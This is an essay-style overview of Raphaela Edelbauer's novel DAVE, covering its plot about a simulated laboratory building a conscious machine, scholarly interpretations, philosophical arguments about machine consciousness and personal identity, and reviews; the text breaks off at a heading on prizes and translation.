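# Raphaela Edelbauer's novel DAVE and her views on building a conscious machine

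## Raphaela Edelbauer and the story of DAVE

Raphaela Edelbauer is an Austrian novelist, born in Vienna in 1990. Her second novel, *DAVE* (2021), won that year's Austrian Book Prize. It is about a sealed laboratory where everyone is trying to build Dave, a machine with human consciousness, and about the programmer whose memories will become the machine's mind.

Edelbauer grew up in Hinterbrühl in Lower Austria and studied Sprachkunst (literary writing) at the University of Applied Arts in Vienna. She has written librettos for contemporary operas, according to Literaturhaus Wien's *Raphaela Edelbauer* (2019). Her book *Entdecker* ("Discoverers", 2018), subtitled a poetics, won the main prize at the Rauris literature festival. In the same year she won the audience award at the Ingeborg Bachmann competition, where authors read their texts aloud to a jury. Barbara Kadletz, who profiled her for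 Buchkultur (2021), reports that Edelbauer has lifted weights during readings.

Her first novel, *Das flüssige Land* (2019, in English *The Liquid Land*), was shortlisted for both the German and the Austrian Book Prize. In it, a physicist goes to bury her parents in a town that is sinking into the tunnels beneath it, where the townspeople hid the bodies of murdered concentration camp prisoners in 1945. *Die Inkommensurablen* (2023) follows three young people through Vienna on the eve of the First World War. Baumgart (2024) finds in *Chronotopische Landschaften in den fantastischen Romanen Raphaela Edelbauers* that in both novels and in *DAVE*, Edelbauer turns something that exists only in people's heads into a place they can walk through. According to DAI Heidelberg's *Raphaela Edelbauer*, her next novel, *Die echtere Wirklichkeit* (2025), is about an activist group called Aletheia that fights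 for absolute truth, and a young newcomer, Byproxy, who moves into its squat.

Klett-Cotta published the 432-page *DAVE* in January 2021, and btb brought out the paperback in March 2023. The novel had no English edition when M. A. Orthofer reviewed it for *the complete review* in January 2021. Four years later, the literary scholar Nicole Brandstetter, writing in English, quoted the novel in machine translation. The *Dave* entry in New Books in German, a guide for foreign publishers, lists a website named Jetzt Dave ("Now Dave"). The name matches a chant that the laboratory's inhabitants take up late in the story.

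### The laboratory

The story is set in an unspecified future, inside a building that nobody leaves. Orthofer, in *the complete review*, gives the population as 118,998, including 11,654 programmers who work in three shifts. The rest cook, clean, teach, nurse and keep the machinery running. Humanistische Union's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a review from a German civil rights association, gives only 2,000 programmers and 20,000 helpers. Its lower number of programmers is hard to reconcile with the novel's first chapter, where a newcomer puts the number at four thousand, about one shift by Orthofer's count.

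Rank rises with the floors. At the bottom are factories and slums, whose residents do the work that the laboratory holds in low regard, including medicine and cleaning. The programmers are in the middle and the leadership is at the top. The fifth floor has a promenade with a wood of real birches under artificial light and taped birdsong. Dave stands in a central laboratory where only the professors and a few engineers may work. The inhabitants call the machine "he", and almost nobody asks why. A huge photograph over the main hall shows four young programmers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1958, whom the laboratory reveres as its founders.

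The goal is Strong AI, a machine with human-like general intelligence, self-awareness and autonomy. The programmers have so far worked toward it by writing scripts, small programs that each teach Dave to handle one situation, such as ordering in a restaurant or returning a compliment. Each programmer gets one script a month, and about half a million scripts exist when the story begins. Roughly every two weeks, the staff send Dave through a virtual environment to see how well he copes without help.

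The inhabitants' only source of knowledge about the outside world is Dr Babusch, a raw materials specialist who also teaches that overpopulation and climate change made the earth uninhabitable. Brandstetter (2025), in *Beyond Knowledge*, points out that her lessons also keep people in the building, because she concludes that humanity is too stupid to survive unaided and that only an all-knowing machine can save it. Some of her history is grotesque. Orthofer cites a passage in which girls reach childbearing age at four and children pour into the world like Niagara. The narrator does not wonder until well into the book whether there was a catastrophe, and he then notices that he has never asked.

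The inhabitants also disagree about what Dave is for. Those known in the laboratory as Transhumanists want to merge with him and leave their bodies behind. The Neoterrans want to keep their bodies and use Dave to carry human knowledge into the universe.

### Syz becomes the model

The narrator is Syz, a twenty-eight-year-old programmer. His father raised him alone and drilled him in mathematics so harshly that Syz broke with him when he started university and changed his surname so that his father could never find him. Syz is good at his job, but for some reason he has not been promoted.

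In the first scene, Syz wakes with a start over his work as the alarm for the late shift sounds. He cannot remember what came just before. His friend Pawel has written lines by T. S. Eliot over the door, in which the end of all exploring is "to arrive where we started and know the place for the first time". Syz feels they should remind him of something he had carefully laid out in his mind before he dozed off, but he cannot recall it.

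Syz is late to train a new colleague, Khatun, a school doctor who wants to move into programming because she has discovered that she does not like people. She is unimpressed by Dave and asks why he is male and whether anyone has decided which problem he will solve. Syz, who believes in the project as others believe in God, falls in love with her immediately, and the two walk in circles round the open-plan office until after two in the morning. When she hugs him goodbye, her scent brings back a memory of something in the future, which he calls an inverse déjà vu.

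Soon afterwards the central alarm goes off. Pawel later tells him that the cause was a routine simulation called "Inviting someone". A programmer had overlooked an error that swapped subject and object, so Dave cut up the guest, put him in the pot with onions and served the joint of beef a glass of wine. The simulation then began calling up scripts that had nothing to do with dinner, among them "Following a signpost" and "Planning a renovation". The number of scripts running at once rose from 200 to 4,000 to 10,000, none of them stopped, and the servers overheated. More than four thousand people spend the night in the depths of the building, throwing water on hot metal and tearing out cables with shirts wrapped round their hands.

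Syz loses the others in the smoke. He finds an administrator's card on the floor, which opens every door in the laboratory and has no name or photograph on it, and he hides it in his shoe. As narrator, he counts three wrong decisions he made that day: straying from the crowd, hiding the card, and deciding hours later to keep it.

Accounts of what happens next differ. In New Books in German's summary, kidnappers take Syz to the central laboratory one night, and the director tells him he is the chosen one. Baumgart writes that he is chosen seemingly at random. Orthofer, who thinks Syz an odd choice, writes that the scientists say an algorithm found him to be the most suitable candidate. These accounts are compatible because the algorithm is only the scientists' explanation to Syz, and the ending gives him good reason to doubt it.

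Half a million scripts have not produced a mind, so the head of research, Professor Fröhlich, has a new plan. According to the laboratory's "person hypothesis", Dave can act only if his makers model him on one particular person. Syz will be that person. In 200 copying sessions he will narrate the memories that formed him, and the scientists will program them into Dave. At first he is thrilled. He gets a large pay rise, access to the inner laboratory and a copy of Frances Yates's *The Art of Memory*, a history of memory techniques.

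### The gaps

Then his memories become unreliable. In one session he describes watching a lobotomy as a young man, and the others tell him that doctors gave up the operation centuries ago. When he searches his memory for proof, the scene falls apart like a dream.

The building is no more reliable. A stranger named Mandelbrot, who seems to know a great deal about it, talks to Syz about the ring-shaped prison its designers used as a model. He also describes the science-fiction writer Philip K. Dick's idea that time runs in circles like the groove of a record, so that people sometimes remember the future. While they talk, workers are already altering the walls. The renovation speeds up until people who leave their rooms in the morning return at night to find the corridors rebuilt, and Syz walks into a wall where he remembers a window.

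The worst of these breaks involves Khatun. When Syz meets her again, they misunderstand each other until he realizes she thinks they saw each other two days ago and made a date for Friday. By his reckoning, that was seven months and three days ago.

Syz also learns that he is not the first model. His predecessor, Arthur Witteg, was a computing prodigy who got into trouble as a child, later turned against the experiment and vanished. Syz fears that he will vanish too once he has told his last story. Witteg looks like him, and a personnel file shows that Witteg had the same encounters with Khatun and went on to marry her. Syz thinks the file contradicts "space, time and logic, so it had to be wrong".

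Anonymous notes urge him on. The laboratory grows fanatical as its leaders announce that Dave is nearly finished. People work through the night and chant for the machine, even as the building decays. Pawel dies. While Syz is narrating in the two-hundredth and last session, Fröhlich suddenly calls him Arthur and reproaches him for his arrogance, and a crack seems to run through the room.

### Outside, and back to the beginning

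Syz, who has already decided to leave, gets out of the laboratory, and the outside air does not kill him. He falls onto ochre ground in a hot wasteland strewn with rubbish, with the laboratory behind him as a black monolith. He meets a woman who is Khatun, or looks like her, but her way of speaking shows that she is a program. He sees a whole wing of the laboratory swing out, rotate and rejoin the building the wrong way round, and he runs.

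Syz comes to a restaurant lined with mirrors, where everything happens over and over. One of his thousand reflections steps out of its frame and sits down opposite him. It is a digital likeness of Witteg, who makes Syz promise to kill him before he will explain anything. Syz promises, but after hearing the explanation he does not do it. Brandstetter interprets Witteg's death as the only way out of the simulation, which would mean that Syz leaves him trapped there by breaking his promise. This interpretation would explain Witteg's otherwise strange request.

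Back in the laboratory, Syz investigates Mandelbrot and finds the same face again. He, Witteg and Mandelbrot are "triplets united by the wrinkled chronology of an irrational world". In Baumgart's reconstruction, which is the clearest, Witteg created Dave and modelled him on himself. The laboratory is Witteg's memory palace, a set of imagined rooms for storing what he remembers, which he turned into a virtual world. Its main hall is the campus where he studied, and its inhabitants are people he knew. Witteg planted the impossible dates, moving walls and mirrors as inconsistencies so that Dave would investigate them and find out what he is.

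Dave is Syz, who has been living inside the machine he thought he was helping to build. The story that an algorithm picked him from thousands of programmers is therefore also false. The program runs in a loop, restarting and wiping Dave's memory every time he recognises himself. Meanwhile, years pass in the real world, which the novel never shows, and the real Witteg grows old. Eventually he writes his aged self into the program as Mandelbrot, who approaches Syz because he can see from above what Syz cannot see from within.

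In the last pages, Syz sees himself on a stage and, at the same time, in every atom of everything else. Edelbauer describes this in almost the same words she used in the prologue for the first living cell, with which the cosmos became aware of itself. Then the system restarts. The final paragraph opens as the first chapter did, with the clock turning over, the late shift's alarm and a man waking with a start. The book ends with him looking at Eliot's lines and not knowing what they should remind him of.

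## What would make the machine conscious

On her first evening in the office, Khatun starts to calculate how fast the scripts are being written. Four thousand programmers each write one a month, or 48,000 a year. Syz replies that even an idiot has mastered millions of them. At this pace, the laboratory's half a million scripts represent about ten years of work, and it would need another decade to reach its first million. Edelbauer hints in the same conversation that more scripts would not help. Khatun has the impression that Dave fails more often every year, and Syz admits that tiny connections, such as prepositions, are often missing.

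In the simulated dinner that overheats the servers, putting the guest in the pot is an ordinary bug that a programmer could fix. The flood of irrelevant scripts that follows is a deeper fault, because Dave has ten thousand skills and no way of telling which one matters. Philosophers call this the frame problem. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that must rescue its spare battery from a room with a bomb in it. The robot is still working out what it can ignore when the bomb goes off. Another script would not solve Dave's problem, because Dave would also have to know when to use it.

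Plieseis, in *Raphaela Edelbauers DAVE* (2023), describes the scripts as ready-made speech acts and patterns of behaviour. Plieseis also lists the novel's thought experiments, including John Searle's Chinese room, in which a person who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook for matching symbols. The answers convince Chinese speakers outside that someone in the room understands them, although nobody does. By the same reasoning, Dave could order in a restaurant without a mistake and understand nothing. The laboratory's machine cannot choose and may not understand, and the new theory addresses the first of these problems.

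### The person hypothesis

In Baumgart's account of the reasoning, Dave must be able to set priorities in order to act, and those priorities must depend on his motives. Motives require some individuality, and therefore a personality, so his makers must model him on one particular person.

The link between acting and priorities is the soundest part of the argument, and the dinner is good evidence for it. The next steps, from priorities to motives and from motives to personality, work only if "motive" changes its meaning between them. In the second chapter Syz recounts the laboratory's heroic history of computing, including the early chess program Mac Hack and Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997. A chess program ranks moves and plays the best one it finds without wanting anything. If the goal of winning that its programmers gave it counts as a motive, then a motive requires no personality.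 If a motive is something felt, a personality looks more necessary, but a machine can set priorities without motives, as chess programs do.

A defender of the hypothesis could fairly object that chess is too easy a case, because only winning counts in it, whereas Dave must weigh a dinner against a fire and no programmer can rank everything in advance. This shows that Dave needs some general way of weighing things up, but not that he needs a biography. Edelbauer's own prologue also counts against the biography, because in it the cosmos becomes aware of itself when a bacterium flicks its flagellum for the first time, and a bacterium has no life story. Newborn babies want milk even though they have hardly any life story either.

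The conclusion is the weakest step. People acquire their personalities by living, without being copies of anyone. Syz tells Khatun that Dave will one day have experiences of his own and develop a thirst for knowledge, which sounds like another way to acquire a personality. The best case for copying one real person is practical. Thousands of programmers with different ideas of what matters wrote the scripts, whereas a single person's preferences already fit together more or less, so copying Syz could be a sensible shortcut. But it would only produce a machine that can act, and the hypothesis contains no argument that such a machine would feel anything.

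Plieseis compares the idea with a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Edelbauer quotes in the novel. Bostrom suggests that the human brain could serve as a template for machine intelligence, and says the timing depends on how fast neuroscience develops. The laboratory asks Syz to talk instead of using neuroscience.

### What a narrated memory carries

Each memory that Syz recounts in a copying session is translated twice, from experience into words and from words into code, and part of the experience can be lost. Khatun's scent, for example, affects Syz more than anything she says that evening, but in a session he could only state that she had a scent and that it moved him. Dave could use that statement to predict what Syz would do when he met her again, but Dave would not have smelled the scent himself.

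Many philosophers would reply that this depends on how detailed the copy is. They are functionalists, who hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role, so the smell of Khatun is whatever makes Syz remember, hope and walk another lap round the office. On this view, a copy that reproduced all of those effects would lack nothing. But two hundred conversations could not record them all, and the laboratory badly underestimates the task. In Syz's history of computing, a mere two gigabytes are enough to simulate a whole human being. The next sentence is about storing genomes, so the figure is presumably the size of a genome, which would not be enough, because identical twins have the same genome but different memories.

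The sessions also pass on errors. Syz describes the lobotomy as sincerely as anything else, though he cannot have seen one. Such errors may not matter much for the person hypothesis, since people's priorities depend on what they believe happened to them, but they matter a great deal for knowledge. Brandstetter cites the philosopher Federico Luzzi, who holds that memory at best preserves what a person knew and never improves on it. Syz is often wrong, and on this view the sessions would give Dave no more knowledge than Syz has.

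Then it turns out that Syz is the machine. At least in the story, copying a person has produced someone who sweats, falls in love and burns his shirt. Some details look different on a second reading. For example, when Syz meets Khatun, he pours hot coffee over his trousers and does not flinch, which could be embarrassment or a sign that he is a machine.

Dave never speaks under his own name in the novel. Plieseis contrasts him with the supercomputer in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, which lectures to an audience of scientists, and suggests reading the whole narration as Dave's speech, which he produces by running the simulation. If so, readers are like the scientists at the copying sessions, with a long first-person account and no way to check whether anyone felt what it describes. Edelbauer can decide that Dave is conscious because she invented him, but the story cannot show that narrated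 memories would make a real machine conscious.

### Three versions of one man

Even if the copying works, it is unclear who the copy is. Syz, Witteg and Mandelbrot have the same face and remember the same childhood with a violent father. Baumgart finds that they differ in who they think they are, and that the novel's pronouns keep changing. Syz refers to Witteg as "he", but there is a remark about a woman who took "our" virginity, and near the end Syz calls Witteg's wife "my" wife.

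John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person over time. His view leads to a contradiction when applied to the three men. Syz and Mandelbrot both remember Witteg's childhood, so on this view both are Witteg, and therefore they are one person. But when they talk to each other, Mandelbrot knows what the building is and Syz does not, and one person cannot both know and not know the same thing at the same moment. Baumgart calls the men three versions of the same person only insofar as memories establish identity.

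In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit responded to such cases by giving up the question of who is identical with whom. He thought that what matters is how much of a person's memories and character continues, and that this can continue in several people at once. His view suits the novel better, because Syz and Mandelbrot both continue Witteg's life, from different points in it, and neither has to be him. Witteg and Syz also have separate wills, since Witteg wants to die and Syz will not kill him.

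Each restart erases Syz's memories of the previous round but leaves him with Witteg's childhood memories. If memory determines who a person is, the new Syz is closer to Witteg than to the previous Syz. The successive Syzes would then be more like brothers than stages of one life, and each would cease to exist when he recognized himself.

Syz's claim to the wife is weak by the same standard. He learned of the marriage from a personnel file and does not remember it. Baumgart calls this an appropriation of memory, which seems right, because a copy that reads about its original can start to say "my" about things it knows only as facts.

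Plieseis is less willing to say who is who among the three men. Mandelbrot shares his name with Benoît Mandelbrot, the mathematician who coined the term "fractal" for shapes made up of smaller copies of themselves, and Witteg invented a link between humans and machines called Fractalite. Plieseis borrows Jean Baudrillard's idea of a "fractal subject", a self that splits into many small, similar selves, and concludes that nobody can say for certain who is telling the story. Plieseis also reports that Edelbauer left the form open on purpose, which is a reason not to treat any reconstruction as final, including Baumgart's, although Syz says a good deal outright in the last forty pages that supports hers. Syz calls the three of them "triplets", which implies that they have the same origin but are separate people.

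### Knowledge that nobody wrote in

Copying a person leaves a second problem unsolved, which Baumgart considers central to the novel. Intelligence requires self-knowledge, but a machine's knowledge of itself comes from its programmers. If Witteg had written "You are Dave, a program" into the code, Dave could have repeated the sentence without having discovered anything about itself.

This explains the mirrors. Witteg plants inconsistencies and leaves Dave to draw the conclusion. Each moved wall or impossible date makes Syz ask what kind of world would allow it. Baumgart adds a second purpose, since a Dave who pursues his own aims would be harder for people to misuse. This agrees with the account in Plieseis, where Witteg comes to see Dave as a technology of control and secretly plants bugs in him before vanishing.

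Witteg planted the clues too, and presumably the curiosity that makes Syz follow them. This is a weaker objection than it looks, because a teacher who sets a puzzle has not solved it for the pupil, and nobody chooses to be curious. A more serious objection is that the mirrors alone don't show Syz what the laboratory is. He dismisses even Witteg's personnel file as a mistake, and understands only after Witteg's likeness explains the memory palace to him in the restaurant.

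The older Witteg is there for a different reason. Baumgart argues that a present self can never fully recognise itself. When Syz looks at a double and thinks "that is me", he knows something that the double does not, which makes the two different. A future self already has that knowledge, so the match can succeed only with a future self. Nobody can meet their future self in ordinary life, but it is possible in a program, because Witteg goes on ageing outside it and can write his older self in as Mandelbrot. Brandstetter describes the same difficulty with the image of a brain in a tank, which cannot see that it is in one, whereas Mandelbrot has a bird's-eye view.

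The argument shows only that nobody can have a complete and up-to-date picture of himself. This is true of people too, and they still know who they are. The argument also replaces one gap with another, since Mandelbrot has lived years that Syz has not. Mandelbrot's outside view is also second-hand. He is code in the same program as Syz, and he sees it from above only because a man outside wrote down what can be seen from there.

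The Humanistische Union's reviewer raises a more basic doubt, that computers cannot arrive at insights of their own, and attributes it to Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist who wrote *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). So broad a claim is hard to defend, because in 1996 a computer program proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to settle for some sixty years. Penrose's actual argument is narrower and starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, a statement that is true if and only if those rules cannot prove it. The rules cannot prove it, so it is true, and a mathematician can see this. Penrose concludes that mathematical understanding cannot consist in following such rules, which is all a computer does.

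Hilary Putnam made the main reply in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument. The mathematician can prove only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a computer that follows those rules can prove this too. To prove the statement itself, the mathematician would have to know that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about rules as complicated as those of a human mind would be. So Gödel's theorem does not give people an advantage over machines. It limits both if human reasoning is a kind of computation, which is the point in dispute. Penrose defended the argument at length, but most logicians who have written about it side with Putnam. The theorem therefore does not rule Dave out, though this does not show that he is possible.

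### The building as a mind

The memory palace began as an aid for public speakers. A speaker pictures a building, puts a striking image for each point of the speech in a different room, then mentally walks through the rooms to collect the images in order. Cicero traced the method to the Greek poet Simonides, who could identify the dead after a banqueting hall collapsed because he remembered where each guest had sat. Syz reads about it early in the novel. Brandstetter points out that Fröhlich also mentions memory techniques in the first copying session, and that Syz cannot remember it.

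Witteg's palace reverses the order used by ancient speakers, who imagined a building inside a mind they already had. Dave starts with the building, a closed world where pieces of information are things and people he can come across, and his mind is supposed to develop as he walks through it.

Baumgart goes further and reads the building as Dave's mind. She argues that the world of the story and its narrator are practically identical, so the walls move when Syz begins to think differently. Her best evidence is his statement near the end: "I had no head at all, I had only the space." An earlier line also supports her reading. While showing Khatun round in the first chapter, Syz remarks that Dave really consists of the whole laboratory, and that he often imagines the working memory as all of its inhabitants. Plieseis, who also thinks that Dave and the building belong together, attributes this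 line to Mandelbrot. But Syz says it, which makes it better evidence, because he is describing himself without knowing it.

This reading also explains details that otherwise look decorative. During the dinner, Dave loads scripts for no apparent reason, including "Planning a renovation", and later the whole building is under renovation. The Humanistische Union's reviewer quotes a late passage about Sophia, the figure of wisdom in Gnostic religion, in which everything that happens around her in her earthly home is really herself. If the same is true of Dave, the mirrors are parts of him, and he is investigating himself when he investigates them. Khatun's doubts about the project would then also be Dave's.

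Calling Syz "practically identical" to Dave is still a little too strong, because the building constantly surprises him and he cannot make it do anything. Baumgart allows at one point that he may be only a part of Dave, which fits the story better. He is the part that says "I", and he resembles people in this respect, since they too do not control much of what goes on in their heads and find out about it late.

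### What the loop does to the result

Mandelbrot calls Philip K. Dick's circular time "orthogonal time". It resembles a record, which holds the whole piece of music at once while the needle determines only which part is playing. This almost literally describes a program that restarts. Syz's future has already happened in an earlier round, so when Khatun's scent reminds him of the future, he may be picking up a trace of the past.

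Plieseis found a well-hidden example. During a conversation with Mandelbrot, Syz notices an ugly relief over a door, showing two men in a restaurant, one eating at a table and the other lifeless on the floor, under the word "Fraternitas". A few pages later the wall is smooth and has the Eliot quotation on it. The relief foreshadows the meeting with Witteg more than two hundred pages later. But Syz does not kill Witteg in the round that Edelbauer narrates, so the relief shows either another round or something that Witteg is still waiting for.

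The comparison to a record is imperfect because nobody can add to a record while it plays. Witteg wrote Mandelbrot into the program after it had been running for years, so the earliest rounds must have taken place without him, and later ones could differ again.

The mirrors were supposed to give Dave self-knowledge so that he could pursue his own aims. In each round of the loop he reaches it, but the program restarts before he can use it. Readers of the novel disagree about how much this diminishes his awakening. Charlotte Coch, in a 2023 essay on energy and information in science fiction, connects the awakening with the birth of the universe in the prologue, which would make it an event of cosmic size. But Brandstetter also reports Coch's view that the Eliot lines, by returning unchanged at the end, become a loop that contains no information. Syz comes back knowing nothing, unlike Eliot's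 traveller, who returns and knows the place for the first time.

According to Brandstetter, Syz both knows and does not know that he is Dave. She takes her terms from the philosopher Rik Peels, who distinguishes several kinds of ignorance. Syz begins in "deep ignorance", since the idea that he might be Dave has never entered his mind. As the clues accumulate, he either withholds judgement or refuses to believe them. Then he understands, and the restart returns him to the beginning. Brandstetter argues that the knowledge is still there in hidden form because the earlier rounds leave traces, so neither "knowing" nor "ignorant" describes him any longer. She calls his condition "beyond knowledge". In one copying session, Syz talks about a place in the human mind that is like a Möbius strip, a twisted band with only one side, and does not notice that this applies to him.

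Taken strictly, "at once" depends on Dick's picture of time, in which all the rounds exist together. Without that picture, Syz knows something and then forgets it. A more modest reading is that the program contains the information but the narrator cannot get at it, as when a person has a name on the tip of his tongue. The opening scene, in which Syz puzzles over the Eliot quotation, describes this kind of failure to recall.

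Brandstetter then applies the idea to societies full of data, where people exist in many versions on different platforms and, in her view, can no longer forget. The novel supports this only partly. Witteg's file, the relief and the scent survive, but Syz forgets everything he has found out, every time.

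## The machine as saviour, and how the book was received

Syz forgets his discoveries every time the program restarts, but he always wakes up believing in Dave. On the first evening he tells Khatun that Dave will one day lead people by the hand like small children. He compares Dave to a god, "only much better", because Dave is real. He also calls Dave "the beginning and the end of everything", a title God claims in the Book of Revelation.

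As narrator, Syz admits that he was trying to impress her, but he also means what he says. When the servers overheat that night, he crawls under a desk to save data and feels himself becoming part of a future universal consciousness. He thinks of the medieval mystic Heinrich Seuse, who could not tell whether his soul was still in his body. Then a stranger snaps the laptop shut and asks what he is doing there. The office is empty because everyone else has gone down to the server halls, where people are burning themselves on hot metal.

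Edelbauer also gives the laboratory a sacred history. Syz begins the second chapter by remarking that every movement craves a founding myth, then describes the photograph of the four MIT programmers in religious terms. They sit round an IBM computer like early Christians, and the picture is worn from reverent handling. He says that the four called themselves priests. In Steven Levy's *Hackers* (1984), the best-known history of the group, the priests are the staff who kept students away from that computer, so the laboratory's version gives the rebels the name of the people they rebelled against. Syz also dates one press photograph to both 1977 and 1964 without noticing the contradiction, which could be Edelbauer's slip or one of the inconsistencies that Witteg planted.

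### The case for a saviour

The best argument for the creed starts from Dr Babusch's lesson that people ruined the earth through stupidity. If a lack of intelligence caused the ruin, more intelligence is the natural remedy. Babusch also expects the machine to be objective.

Syz expects Dave to improve himself, which gives him an answer to the objection that a species too stupid to save itself is also too stupid to build its saviour. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so people would need to build only the first one. On this view, the programmers only have to build a machine that can work out how to save humanity.

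Professor Fröhlich, the head of research, is more ambitious. He wants Dave to eliminate "the idea of the problem itself" rather than work through a list of problems. He says that once an endless cognitive force can penetrate everything, questions will disappear, even if not all of them are answered. Questions do sometimes disappear without an answer. Chemists once asked how much phlogiston, a supposed fire substance, a piece of wood contained. They never found out, and they stopped asking when they understood that burning is a reaction with oxygen. Fröhlich expects the same to happen to everything that people now find difficult.

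The people in the laboratory cannot check this argument's first premise, because only Babusch reports on the catastrophe. Syz walks outside and survives, but that does not refute her account, since the wasteland belongs to the same program as the building. Even if her history is true, it does not show that people failed through stupidity. People can understand climate change and still disagree about who should give something up to stop it. Syz also leaves out Good's condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

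Fröhlich's plan has a similar weakness. The phlogiston question rested on a factual mistake, and better knowledge removed it. But many problems exist because things are not as somebody wants them to be, and when people want different things, no amount of knowledge can solve the problem. The laboratory's factions are an example. The Transhumanists hope to become immortal by dissolving into Dave, whereas in the Neoterrans' version of the future, Syz describes the computer as an altar server to the drive for knowledge. The two sides therefore disagree about whether Dave is a god or a servant, and Syz calls both conclusions equally legitimate. Even if an all-knowing Dave told each side exactly what would follow from its plan, they could still want different futures.

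### Khatun's questions

Khatun raises this difficulty on her first evening, when she asks whether anyone has agreed on the problem Dave is supposed to solve. She suspects that the laboratory is building a universal device and will look for uses afterwards. To her, Dave resembles Syz's fitness tracker, which measures his pulse, breathing and temperature and then works out what is wrong with him. Syz answers that there are enough problems already. He adds that the Wright brothers did not have to decide where to fly before they built an aeroplane, because it could fly anywhere.

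This is a good reply for tools, since people often find the best uses for an invention long after making it. But a pilot decides where an aeroplane goes, whereas Syz expects Dave to take people by the hand, so Dave would choose the destination. The Wrights also knew that success meant getting their machine off the ground, and they could see whether it had happened. Nobody in the laboratory has described a world without problems clearly enough to recognise one if Dave produced it.

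Khatun also asks why Dave is a "he", and Syz ignores the question. All four founders in the photograph are men, but women work in the office as software engineers, so the pronoun does not simply match the staff. The end of the novel gives a better explanation, that Witteg modelled Dave on himself. This is awkward for the creed, because Babusch recommends the machine for its future objectivity, while the person hypothesis requires it to have one particular man's priorities, so people who let Dave lead them would be following Arthur Witteg.

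Khatun also asks what will happen to the programmers when Dave is finished, and Syz says he does not understand what she means. He has just refused her chocolate, citing its sugar content and the risk to his heart, but now he takes a piece.

### Life under the creed

Daily life in the laboratory gives further grounds for doubt. Khatun puts herself in the bottom twenty per cent because she is a doctor, and she calls medicine and her parents' cleaning work typical first-floor jobs. Near the escalator, a woman in her mid-seventies sells coffee with the help of her mother, who is almost blind and bent at a right angle. The people in the laboratory plan to abolish problems, but conditions on the first floor still force the old woman to work. Syz finds this embarrassing every time, and takes his double espresso to the lift.

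The programmers are better off, but they are exhausted. Their shifts last eight or ten hours before overtime, they sleep in shared berths, and Pawel drinks three energy drinks after work. One woman has taped kitchen-roll tubes between her glasses and her screen to shut out the room. After the night in the server halls, Syz has two hours until his next shift. The reviewer for the Humanistische Union describes contests in which programmers work for hours without a break and take drugs until they are completely worn out. Good results can bring promotion, and Syz may never have risen because he does not take part. The founding myth makes such habits look noble, and Syz admires the first hackers for programming seventy-two hours at a stretch and then lying unconscious for twelve.

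His vocabulary has adapted too. He blames imprecision in the simulations on the poor quality of "Menschmaterial" (human material). When Khatun laughs, he corrects himself to "our hardware", which she thinks is no better. In 1999 a jury of German linguists picked a nearly identical word, "Menschenmaterial", as the worst of the twentieth century.

The emergency plan shows most clearly that Dave comes before people. When the alarm sounds, a crowd gathers round the central laboratory to rescue Dave's most valuable components, and the programmers run to save data. Shop assistants, teachers, old people and families have no part in the plan and struggle to get out of the way. Within hours, cleaners have polished the corridors white again, and Syz finds the calm disturbing.

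Brandstetter notes that the laboratory keeps its inhabitants loyal through a surveillance system called Red Eccles as well as through Babusch's lessons. She compares the system with the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a single guard could observe every inmate. The inmates could not tell when he was looking, so they would have to behave as if he always were. The philosopher Michel Foucault regarded this self-discipline as the main effect of the design. Syz has already learned it when he finds the administrator's card, and he pretends to tie his shoelaces until he is sure that nobody is watching.

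Bentham's prison was also the model for the building, as Mandelbrot tells Syz. Dave stands in the middle, so the inhabitants have put their future god where the prison guard would be. But Dave is also Syz, who is locked in with everyone else and understands the building less well than Mandelbrot does.

In its description of the paperback, btb asks what purpose Dave really serves and who will profit from him. The Humanistische Union's reviewer looks for the answer in companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon, which promise a better world while society has no means of controlling what they develop. The comparison fits the laboratory's promises and hierarchy, but it fits less well when it comes to profit, because the sealed laboratory has no customers.

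Late in the book, the novel gives its own, more personal answer. The building is Witteg's memory palace, so the factories, the slums and the tired programmers belong to his experiment. In the last copying session, Fröhlich calls Syz Arthur, accuses him of telling the world "that it happened for the sake of knowledge", and asks whether he can keep up this fiction at night. Fröhlich had promised an end to all questions, but he now suspects that megalomania was behind the project.

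This complicates the novel's social criticism. If the old woman at the coffee stand exists only in a program, it is unclear whether anyone has exploited her. It is hard to argue that simulated people do not suffer, because Syz is simulated too and the ending depends on taking his inner life seriously. Khatun's mechanical way of speaking in the wasteland suggests that Syz is a special case, but in the office she is quicker and more sceptical than he is, and nothing about her seems mechanical.

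### Reviews

Praise for *DAVE* came early. On 24 January 2021, Denis Scheck called it a "Geistesblitz", a flash of inspiration, on his television programme *Druckfrisch*. On the same day, Daniel Grabner of the Austrian radio station FM4 said that it worked as an exciting tech novel, as a critique of unconditional belief in progress and as a contribution to the debate about AI and consciousness. New Books in German, a guide meant to interest foreign publishers, quotes both men, and its own reader, Feline Charpentier, found the book "genuinely unsettling". One-line quotations like these are used to sell a book, so they show more about how much these critics liked the novel than about why.

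Barbara Kadletz's review in Buchkultur is more useful because she also says what bothered her. She writes that some of the cleverness goes too far and may turn out to be vanity, and that the plot takes one or two turns too many, which wears down even a fairly patient reader. She advises people who know little about the history of programming to keep a device with internet access within reach. She still enjoyed the book. She notes that 2021 might seem late for a novel about AI, but finds little to compare with *DAVE* outside a few genre classics, and thinks it will please both literary purists and well-informed nerds. She calls Fröhlich the "Endboss", the last opponent in a video game, but adds that neither Syz nor the reader can ever be sure who is good and who is evil.

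Her complaint about vanity is easy to illustrate. Syz describes a photograph of computer programmers by quoting, in Italian, a lecture on art from 1664. Some of this is characterisation, since Syz reads Dostoevsky and Proust in the evenings and treats old computers as holy relics. The mismatch is funny, but the whole chapter is written this way, and a reader can get the joke well before the end.

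The extra turns in the plot are harder to judge. New Books in German calls the same story "tightly plotted". Both descriptions can be right, because Witteg's planted inconsistencies have to look like mistakes at first, or Syz would have nothing to investigate. A first-time reader will therefore take some of them for detours. The Humanistische Union's reviewer found the text "not always easy", but gripping.

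### Prizes and translation

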